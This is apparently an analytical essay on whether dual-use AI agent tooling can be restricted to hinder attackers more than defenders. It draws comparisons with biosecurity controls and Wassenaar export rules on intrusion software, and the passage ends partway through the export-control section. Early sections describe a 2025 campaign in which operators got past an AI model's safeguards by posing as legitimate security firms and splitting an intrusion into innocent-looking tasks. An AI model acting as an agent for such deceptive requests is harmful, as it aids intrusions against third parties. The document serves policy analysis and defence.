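# Dual-use agent tooling and whether it can be restricted in defenders' favour

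## What agent tooling is and what restricting it would mean

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools. It might search the web, read a file or run a command, then use the result to choose its next step. *Agent tooling* is what the model acts through: the protocols that connect models to software, the programs that offer tools, the public indexes where people find those programs, and the written instructions people share for particular kinds of work. Much of this tooling is *dual-use*, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes without modification. People who defend computer systems and people who break into them both rely on it.

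In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using its Claude models to attack roughly 30 organisations, a handful of them successfully. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a toolkit that consisted overwhelmingly of open-source programs for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The group's own programming mostly connected those programs to the model, using an open standard available to any developer. Cases like this raise the question of whether a marketplace, a government or a model company could impose a *differential restriction* on agent tooling, meaning one that prevents a larger share of attackers' use than of defenders' use. The alternative is that any restriction would hinder both sides about equally.

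### How an agent acts through tools

A language model only produces output for other software to read, and "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). A developer gives the model a list of tools and the required format for each tool's inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, such as a range of network addresses. The surrounding software runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model then either requests another operation or finishes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' permissions, puts its checks at the tool call because that is where the model's text is turned into an action.

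Anyone trying to regulate tool use would learn little from the request. It contains a name and some arguments, but ordinarily nothing about who owns the target machine or why someone wants to reach it. The operation also usually runs on the user's side. Anthropic runs a few tools itself, including web search, but the vast majority of tool traffic goes to code that its customers wrote. Anthropic sees the request and the result but never receives that code.

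Developers have built several kinds of shared software around this loop. A *protocol* is a common format for the exchange. The main one here is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call external tools and data. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data through that standard. For example, one server might offer a calendar and another a network scanner. A *registry* is a public index where developers list such tools and users find them.

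The Agent Skills standard defines a *skill* as a folder of instructions for a specific task, sometimes with scripts. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a tool to a single system call and a skill to a library routine, because a skill may call many tools in sequence and determines when to stop. This difference affects review, since a reviewer can check a tool's declared inputs and outputs before use but can verify a skill only in part (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*).

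An *attack framework* connects a model to offensive tools and passes the results of each stage of an intrusion to the next. Such frameworks are now public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one called PentAGI, which anyone can download, reproduces much of the scaffolding used in the 2025 campaign.

### One scan, two users

Port scanning is the plainest example of dual use, and it is much older than AI agents. A computer on a network offers its services at numbered ports, and a port scan tries to connect to many ports and records which ones respond. Hrle, Milad and colleagues (2024) explain in *Just a tool, until you stab someone with it* that a defender can use a scan to find machines the organisation has left exposed, and an attacker can use the same scan for reconnaissance. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists network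 scanners among the tools that the 2025 group obtained.

Even the party that receives the scan may be unable to tell the two apart. In December 1999 Scott Moulton, a consultant who maintained a Georgia county's emergency call system, was connecting a police department to it. Worried about the link's security, he scanned the networks involved, including a web server that belonged to a competing firm. The firm noticed and asked what he was doing. He said he worked for the emergency centre and was testing security, but the firm reported him to the police, who arrested him. A federal court held in 2000 that the scan had broken neither the federal nor the state computer crime statute, and the criminal case later ended without a conviction, but by then Moulton had six-figure legal bills. Nmap's *Legal Issues*, part of the manual of a widely used open-source scanner, recounts the case and recommends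 getting written permission before scanning to avoid similar ones. That permission makes the scan legitimate, and it is recorded in a contract or an email, outside the tool.

### What can be seen at each control point

A *control point* is the place where someone applies a restriction, such as the published file, the registry, the user's account or the model. The control point determines which facts a rule can depend on.

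| What the rule depends on | Who can apply it | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Host, registry or marketplace | What the tool is able to do | Who will run it, and against whom |
| Publisher | Registry or marketplace | Which account or domain released it | The publisher's purpose |
| User | Vendor or model company | An account, and any checks its holder has passed | Who is behind a borrowed or stolen account |
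| Target | Software that runs the tool, or the network's owner | The address under test | Whether the owner agreed, without separate proof |
| Behaviour | Model company or operator of the agent | Requests and results over time | The same user's work elsewhere |

Code is the easiest of these to inspect, but dangerous abilities are common. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and scored what each could do separately from whether it showed signs of malicious intent. Half showed evidence of being able to run system commands, and seven in ten had at least one elevated capability, while about one in twenty were judged suspicious or malicious. The sample leaves out both the most popular skills and the unused ones, so these are not rates for whole marketplaces, but the gap is wide enough to show that a ban on capability would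 block a great many skills with no sign of bad intent. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, argue that trust in a skill depends on how its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent works fit together, but the skill's file does not contain the setting.

A registry can require publishers to prove that they own the name they publish under. According to its documentation, the Model Context Protocol registry lets only the owner of a GitHub account or web domain publish under the matching name, and it leaves code scanning to others. This helps prevent impersonation, but it does not show what the publisher, or anyone who downloads the tool, intends to do.

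Rules about users come closer to addressing purpose, since someone can verify a hospital security team's reason for testing. But *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that an agent acting with a person's credential is indistinguishable from that person in every later log. Outside attackers exploit the same weakness. Anthropic's 2026 account includes an intruder who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks against other organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on infrastructure that would attribute an agent's actions to the agent or to the people behind it. This would make it easier to identify who acted, but would not reveal their purpose.

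Someone could check whether a tester has permission to attack a particular target. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) presents an attack framework, NeuroSploit, that requires signed proof of authorisation for each engagement. This gives an honest tester a record to show a client or a court. The paper concedes that its guardrails make authorised testing safer but do not prevent hostile use. This limitation is general, because whoever controls the software that runs a tool can usually remove a check inside that software. *Five Primitives* calls checks within the agent's own process structurally the weakest kind, because they can fail together with the agent they constrain.

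Behaviour over time reveals the most about a user's intent, though often late. In the 2025 campaign, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Only the sustained pattern of activity exposed them, after some intrusions had succeeded. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared that group with the others in a set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group used 30 catalogued attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used, but it stood out for chaining them together through an agent. Since every account in the comparison was already banned, the data do not show how often a professional tester's work would look the same. Anthropic also sees only the use of its own models, so it cannot observe an attacker using an open-weight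 model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

### Malicious tools are a different problem

Much of the research on agent tooling concerns *malicious tools*, which harm the person who installs them. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes the typical case, a skill with hidden code or instructions that send out the user's data or run an attacker's commands. A dual-use tool does what its user wants, and anyone it harms may be a third party who never installed it.

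Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *HarmfulSkillBench*, separate malicious skills from what they call harmful skills, where the user is the attacker. They classified 4,858 of 98,440 skills (4.93%) as harmful, and cyber attacks were the largest category. The figure covers more than attack tools, including, for instance, medical and financial advice that omits human review. The scoring model also read only each skill's name, description and section headings, which give little indication of who will run the skill or with whose permission, so a penetration tester's skill could easily be classified as a cyber attack. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test of how safely agents handle risky skills, avoids this problem by excluding skills whose behaviour is "merely contextual dual-use" and keeping those with hidden harm unrelated to their stated task.

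When a marketplace removes tools that would steal from defenders, it harms defenders only if it also removes legitimate tools by mistake. But removing a working scanner deprives them of a tool they could use. A good record against malicious tools is therefore no evidence that the same marketplace could restrict dual-use tools in defenders' favour.

### Three senses of "neutral"

People who object to restrictions often call tools neutral, which can mean three things. A tool is neutral in *design* if it works the same way for everyone, as a port scanner does. It is neutral in *policy* if its distributor or host treats all users alike. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is deliberately not neutral in this sense. Guru and colleagues describe how the company routes riskier dual-use requests through it so that defensive practitioners can continue their work. A tool is neutral in *effect* if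 attackers and defenders gain or lose equally from it. Offence-defence theorists in international relations study a similar question about weapons.

None of these guarantees another. Around 2007 Britain made it an offence to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for computer crime. The policy targeted attackers, but Nmap's manual reports that this law and a similar German one led some developers of security tools to close their projects or move them abroad. If attackers kept the copies they had, the effect was to disadvantage defenders, though the manual gives no measurements and its author has an obvious stake. NeuroSploit shows a different mismatch. Its guardrails stop a tester from locking staff out of their accounts or going beyond the agreed systems. Authorised testers need these limits and intruders mostly do not, so the design favours defenders, but it leaves intruders'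 capabilities unchanged.

### A test for differential restriction

A rule is differential if it prevents a larger share of attackers' use than of defenders' use. Suppose it blocks a share *k* of a group's use, and a share *s* of the blocked use moves to a substitute, meaning another tool or copy that serves as well. The rule then prevents *k*(1 − *s*) of that group's use.

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

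| Group | Blocked (*k*) | Of those, find a substitute (*s*) | Prevented, *k*(1 − *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 90% | 80% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| Defenders | 20% | 10% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |

The rule blocks attackers at four and a half times the rate it blocks defenders, but once substitutes are counted, it prevents the same share of use in both groups. Better targeting would barely help. Because 80% of blocked attackers find a substitute, even a rule that blocked every attacker would prevent only 20% of their use. If only half could find one, the original rule would prevent 45%.

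The point at which a restriction is applied affects both *k* and *s*. A marketplace that deletes a skill blocks everyone who would have downloaded it there, so *k* is about the same for attackers and defenders, and only a difference in *s* can make the restriction affect them differently. A rule that depends on verified identity can give the two groups different values of *k*, but an attacker willing to use a stolen account has a substitute that an honest defender does not.

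Actual values of *s* are hard to find. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from a search for near-copies among 137,470 skills. One penetration-testing skill had 22 near-copies, 21 of them by other authors, so they would still have been available if the skill's own listing had been deleted. This shows that substitutes exist, but not how many blocked users would look for them or whether attackers would look harder than defenders.

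The test also counts every use equally, but a rule's net effect depends on how much harm or benefit each use brings. If attackers use a tool 100 times a year and do 50 units of harm each time, while defenders use it 1,000 times a year for 1 unit of benefit each time, the 18% rule prevents 900 units of harm and loses 180 units of benefit, so it is worth having even though it is not differential. A differential rule can also do more harm than good. If attackers use a tool 100 times and defenders use it 10,000 times, with 1 unit at stake in each use, a rule that prevents 45% of attackers' uses and 18% of defenders' prevents 45 units of harm but loses 1,800 units of benefit.

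## Biology's rules on publication, funding and DNA synthesis

Governments have more experience restricting dual-use work in biology than in software. An experiment that shows how a virus could spread more easily may help public health laboratories recognise a dangerous strain, but it may also help someone make one. Since the early 2000s, US officials have tried to manage this risk through controls on scientific publication, research funding and the sale of synthetic DNA. Only the controls on DNA sales come close to hindering attackers more than defenders, and they depend on features of the DNA trade that software mostly lacks.

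### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work with similar conclusions, and the US government had paid for both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. H5N1 had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the two teams were looking for genetic markers of spread among mammals, which health authorities could use in surveillance.

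Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, to review both. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that scientists had no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at this stage because of dual-use risk. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and monitoring bird populations did not justify the security risk. The journals could report the findings if they left out the information needed to repeat the experiments.

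Under the plan, authorised researchers would still have received the full details. This would have been a differential restriction in the sense used here, because the redaction would have applied to every reader of the journals, but defenders would have had another way to get the details that attackers lacked.

The plan needed an organisation to decide which researchers in which countries qualified, send them the details and keep those details from spreading further. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told *One Study, Two Paths* that the government "couldn't make redaction work", because no good international mechanism existed for passing on the details and no agency was willing to take the job. The work was also hard to contain by then, because Fouchier had already described his result in public, and co-authors, editors and reviewers had the manuscripts.

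At the end of a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised manuscripts, which gave more detail on how the viruses spread. On 30 March the board reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Its consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against releasing Fouchier's paper in full, disagreed. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he wrote that the revised manuscripts would still directly help someone repeat the work. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

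How much each reason counted is unclear. If the revised papers were less alarming, the board might have reversed itself even with a good system for selective sharing. But Berns's account suggests that the board had no workable middle option, so anyone who thought the findings useful to public health had to favour sharing them with everyone.

Influenza researchers also restricted their own work. In January 2012, 39 of them agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It allowed time for debate, but it bound only the scientists who had agreed to it, who were the people least likely to misuse the results.

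### The Dutch licence case

The Dutch government treated the same manuscript as an export. European Union rules required a licence to send certain dual-use goods, or technical information about them, out of the EU. Highly pathogenic bird flu viruses were on the control list, so the government told Erasmus that Fouchier needed a licence to send his paper to *Science* in the United States. Erasmus replied that the rules exempted basic scientific research and information in the public domain. It applied under protest, received the licence in April 2012 and challenged the requirement in court.

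In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government and against Erasmus. The judges held that the work had a practical aim, so the exemption for basic research did not apply. They also held that the paper went beyond what was already public, even though it built on published methods, because the team's own choices had led to something new. Erasmus appealed. In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, because Erasmus had received its licence and had nothing left to gain from the case. The appeal judges did not decide whether a scientific paper of this kind needs a licence.

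The licence requirement stopped nothing, though it gave a government the chance to refuse. It also fitted poorly with the biosecurity board's first plan. Export rules of this type no longer apply to a finding once it is in the public domain, but details sent privately to selected foreign laboratories may still need a licence. A scientist who shares cautiously can therefore face more paperwork than one who has already published. Security researchers later made a similar complaint about export controls on intrusion software.

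### From the Fink report to the 2026 policy

The idea of singling out certain experiments was older than the H5N1 dispute. In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. It named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published them. These were experiments that would:

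- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- change the range of species it can infect;
- help it to evade diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted scientists to review these experiments, starting with the biosafety committees that many universities already had. It did not propose banning any of them, and it left decisions about publication to researchers and journals. The government created the biosecurity board in response, and in 2007 the board proposed an oversight framework. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how successive administrations left the proposal unanswered until the H5N1 papers drew attention to it in late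 2011. The government issued its first binding policy on 29 March 2012, the day before the board's reversal.

| Rule | Research it covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Seven kinds of result, if the work used any of 15 listed agents and toxins | Funding agencies reviewed the risks and agreed safeguards |
| 2014 pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air | No new federal money while officials studied the risks |
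| 2017 framework | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The health department reviewed proposals before funding them |
| 2024 policy | Nine kinds of result with a longer list of agents, and separately any work expected to make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic | Institutions and funders reviewed the work, with higher-level review for pandemic pathogens |
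| July 2026 policy | Seven kinds of result with any biological agent, if serious harm to society could follow | No federal money, with independent review of borderline proposals |

The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax. The rules therefore addressed two dangers, accidental release and deliberate misuse, and have mixed them ever since. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014) found that there was still no consensus on how to oversee dual-use research. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted its review framework.

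The 2024 policy was meant to merge these strands and take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and told officials to replace the policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The White House released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 28 July 2026.

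The new policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven listed results, if significant harm to society could follow. If a proposal only might produce such a result, an independent body reviews it to make sure the work stays outside the ban. The body should answer within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

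In December 2026 the United States is still moving from one oversight system to another. Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until both the agencies' guidance and the independent review are in place. They affect 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over the policy. The ban does not cover research without federal money, and according to the policy, stopping that research would take further legislation. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must still report relevant privately funded projects once a year.

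### Control by list and control by expected result

The seven results in the 2026 policy are almost the same as those in the 2012 policy, but the government dropped the list of 15 agents and replaced review with a ban. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

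With a list, officials can largely tell from an organism's name whether the rules cover the research. Researchers know in advance whether their work is covered, and two universities will usually reach the same answer. But a list includes only the organisms its writers thought of. Nobody writing one before 2020 could have named the virus that causes COVID-19, and a laboratory may alter an unlisted microbe until it is more dangerous than a listed one. A list used alone also burdens harmless work on listed organisms, which is why the 2012 policy applied only to research that involved both a listed agent and a worrying result.

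A rule based on expected results covers new and altered organisms, but it requires someone to predict what an experiment will do, and scientists often run experiments because they cannot predict the result. The 2017 framework, for example, applied to work "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pathogen. In January 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the health department had given funders no standard for interpreting those words. The 2026 policy is an attempt at a clearer standard. Under it, research has the potential for a given result if relevant experts would expect that result with "non-trivial likelihood". The policy excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely, which still leaves a wide range between "highly unlikely" and "non-trivial" open to interpretation.

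Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight of dangerous pathogen research, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice, 虎嗅网 reports. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Critics can point to the suspended tuberculosis projects, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are broad enough to impede the country's response to future outbreaks, as quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

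The penalties make vague wording more harmful. Lead researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A scientist who is unsure is safer dropping the experiment than guessing and risking five years without grants. This would reduce useful work that the policy permits, although it is too early to know by how much.

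Neither approach identifies purpose. A vaccine developer and an attacker may both need to know which changes would let a virus escape a vaccine. Under the policy, reviewers should weigh a study's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm, so separating good uses from bad ones depends on human judgement.

A funding ban looks weak under the test for differential restriction, because nearly all applicants for federal grants are on the defenders' side, and an attacker with private money or a foreign sponsor loses nothing directly. The better case for the ban is that some results are so dangerous that nobody should produce them, since a virus can escape from even a careful laboratory and attackers can read a published paper. Harm on that scale can justify a rule that restricts defenders' work more than attackers', but only if the banned experiments really are that dangerous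 and yield little that defenders could not learn more safely.

The policy also does not restrict purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. A scientist may use software to design a novel agent, but the restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make it. To make the agent, the scientist will often need to buy DNA.

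### How DNA synthesis screening works

Companies that sell synthetic DNA manufacture sequences that customers send them and ship the result. Laboratories use this service for everything from vaccine research to industrial enzymes. In 2002 researchers chemically synthesised poliovirus, showing that the same technology could make a pathogen. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, private groups then developed screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily, and the government became involved later, mostly in reaction to events. A federal notice, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), set out an early version of official advice.

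A provider compares the ordered sequence with known sequences and, if it finds a worrying match, looks more closely at the customer. Under the 2024 federal framework, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes it, an order raised concern if its closest match belonged to an agent on a federal control list, unless an unregulated organism contained the identical sequence. Providers could also exempt sequences that met this definition but posed no known risk. In effect, this was still control by list, with some allowance for dangerous and harmless organisms sharing much of their DNA.

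The customer check assesses whether the buyer has a legitimate reason for the order, which the sequence alone cannot show. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and it can usually point to an institution, a research programme and a biosafety officer. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, also recommends that customers who pass such material on verify the recipient, and that everyone involved keep records of the transfer.

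For most of this period, companies could decline to take part in screening. The 2024 framework gave them an incentive to screen by making screened purchases a condition of federal life-science funding, but it relied largely on suppliers to declare their own compliance. The May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework. On 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, the White House issued a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which also covers RNA.

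Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life-science money, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers. A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the health and agriculture departments will keep a public list of the approved companies. To qualify, a supplier must:

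- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, through a verified screener;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to federal authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The largest change in how the system works is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the screening standards and test whether screeners meet them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that NIST will also maintain the list of worrying sequences and run mock attacks on screeners and suppliers, whereas the government previously relied on separate companies to vouch for themselves. Buyers who break the rules can lose funding and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

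Screening software has to keep up with design software. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that existing screening tools had missed some AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern, and that a patch made with the tools' developers improved detection but still missed some. Design tools could also mark their output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A provider could use a watermark to tell where a design came from, but only if the designer used a tool that adds one.

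### Who is covered and what the law requires

No US statute yet requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders. The November policy binds recipients of federal funds and affects suppliers because they want to sell to those recipients. It takes full effect in October 2027. Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money may buy from any supplier. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders but provides no way to enforce this. The new policies do not change the separate laws that control possession of certain dangerous agents and export of some biological materials.

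The size of this gap depends on how suppliers respond. A company with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. One that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and NTI notes that it can undercut competitors that do screen. Some American manufacturers have therefore asked for a law requiring screening. Their leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, which FAI announced in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

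*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises interviews from *Science* that raise other objections to the policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy and expects it to make misuse harder, but thinks some important terms are vague. Gronvall said that the rules for benchtop machines apply to new equipment and only encourage manufacturers to buy back or replace old machines. She added that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, so she also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

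Bills in both chambers of Congress would cover the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one that would require every provider selling to US customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In the House, H.R. 10197 was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to committee. NTI wants Congress to combine the House and Senate proposals into one law early in 2027. By then a new Congress will have begun, so sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed.

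American rules do not apply abroad, but they may still influence foreign suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares the US effort with initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American buyers. This is plausible for suppliers that want those buyers, but the US would have no such leverage over others.

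### What the DNA trade has that software lacks

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices would screen both orders and customers. In realistic tests, 90% of providers would correctly identify worrying sequences. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and with little friction, and bad actors could not easily tell which providers might let an order through.

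These aims correspond closely to the two quantities in the test for differential restriction. Easy access keeps the blocked share, *k*, low for defenders, while wide coverage and secrecy about weak providers keep substitution, *s*, low for attackers. Suppose that 80% of companies screen and that 90% of those catch a dangerous order. An attacker who picks a company at random is caught 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, but one who knows which companies do not screen is never caught. The calculation is crude, since companies differ in size and in what they can make, but it shows why a few suppliers that do not screen matter much more if attackers know their names.

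Screening can work because a limited number of companies make a physical product for customers they can identify, since each order requires a delivery address and payment. The companies must receive the sequence before they can make the DNA, so they can check it before the buyer has anything to use. If they refuse an order, the customer cannot get the DNA by copying someone else's file.

Checking the sequence before the customer also helps. Most DNA orders contain nothing that resembles a dangerous pathogen, so the provider can keep its closest questions for a small group of customers, many of whom have an institution to vouch for them. A similar filter for agent tooling would narrow the group much less, because ordinary skills often run system commands, and many attacks need to run them too.

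A user blocked from one source of software also has many more alternatives than a customer whose DNA order is refused. People can download software without an account, copy it at almost no cost and republish it under another name. A DNA company can refuse an order before the customer receives anything, but removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded.

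In both fields, customer checks can fail because a trusted person can be the attacker. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any check on affiliation or purpose. Records and reporting help investigators afterwards and may deter some people, but they do not guarantee that a verified customer is safe.

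Benchtop synthesisers make biology more like software, because buyers can make DNA without ordering it from a company. The November policy addresses this by requiring new machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Manufacturers can build this block into the machines, which few laboratories could make for themselves. The developer of an open-source attack framework can add a similar check, but users can delete it from the code.

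## Export controls on intrusion software

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In 2013 the 41 governments of the Wassenaar Arrangement extended such controls to commercial hacking tools, because Western companies had sold surveillance software to repressive governments. The wording also covered much of what security researchers and testers do, and governments spent the next four years narrowing it. The remaining rules can stop a spyware company from selling to a particular government, but they have almost no effect on tools that anyone can download, including much of the agent tooling described so far.

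### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the 2013 addition

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items, and each member controls exports of those items through its own laws. The arrangement dates from 1996 and now has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India and almost every EU country. It cannot enforce its lists, and members can change them only by consensus. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, count at least 22 non-member states, including Israel, that use the Wassenaar list or the EU's version of it.

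A listed item can still be exported with a licence. The exporter applies for one, and officials look at the buyer and the likely use before they approve or refuse the sale.

Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the 2013 addition to the Arab Spring. The uprisings, which began in late 2010, revealed that governments were using Western companies' software to spy on dissidents. Human rights organisations sued a French company for supplying the Libyan government with equipment that, activists say, enabled the torture of dissidents. In Britain, Privacy International and other groups pressed ministers to use existing law to restrict exports of software that could intercept email, instant messages and webcam footage. The British and French governments then negotiated two additions to the dual-use list. The first covered systems that monitor traffic across internet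 networks. The second, concerning "intrusion software", caused nearly all the later problems.

### What the 2013 text covered

The text defined intrusion software in one place and listed the controlled items in another. Access Now, a digital rights group, cited this separation as one reason people understood the controls so poorly.

The definition of intrusion software has two conditions. The program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract data from the device or change the normal course of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Spyware on a journalist's phone meets both conditions, as do many exploits, which are code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do what an attacker wants.

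None of the controls applied to intrusion software itself. They applied to the things around it.

| Item | Controlled in 2013? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software | No | The spyware on a victim's phone |
| Systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it | Yes | The console from which an operator infects phones and collects their data |
| Software specially designed to develop or produce those systems | Yes | A private toolkit for building the console |
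| Technology required to develop intrusion software | Yes | Unpublished instructions for turning a flaw into a working exploit |

Governments had good reason to leave out the spyware itself, because a control on it would have applied to anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border or sent a sample to a foreign antivirus company. Controlling the console instead let them target vendors such as Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold its Remote Control System to police and intelligence agencies.

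But a penetration tester's product does the same things as that console. It generates an exploit, delivers it to a client's machine and communicates with whatever is now running there. The test is legitimate because the client has permitted it, but, as with a port scan, that permission is not part of the code. A control that defines software by what it does will therefore cover both products.

The control on technology extended further, to research. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, point out that intrusion software is implicitly related to vulnerabilities and exploits, which export rules had not regulated before. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router and writes code that gets past the router's defences and runs a command. The code may be intrusion software, which needs no export licence. But an unpublished explanation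 of how to build the code is technology for developing intrusion software, so sending it to Germany could require a licence, even though the engineers there may need it to fix the flaw.

### The American proposal of 2015

In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, set out how it planned to apply the text and confirmed the broad reading. The controlled systems would include penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find weaknesses, and the controlled technology would include proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

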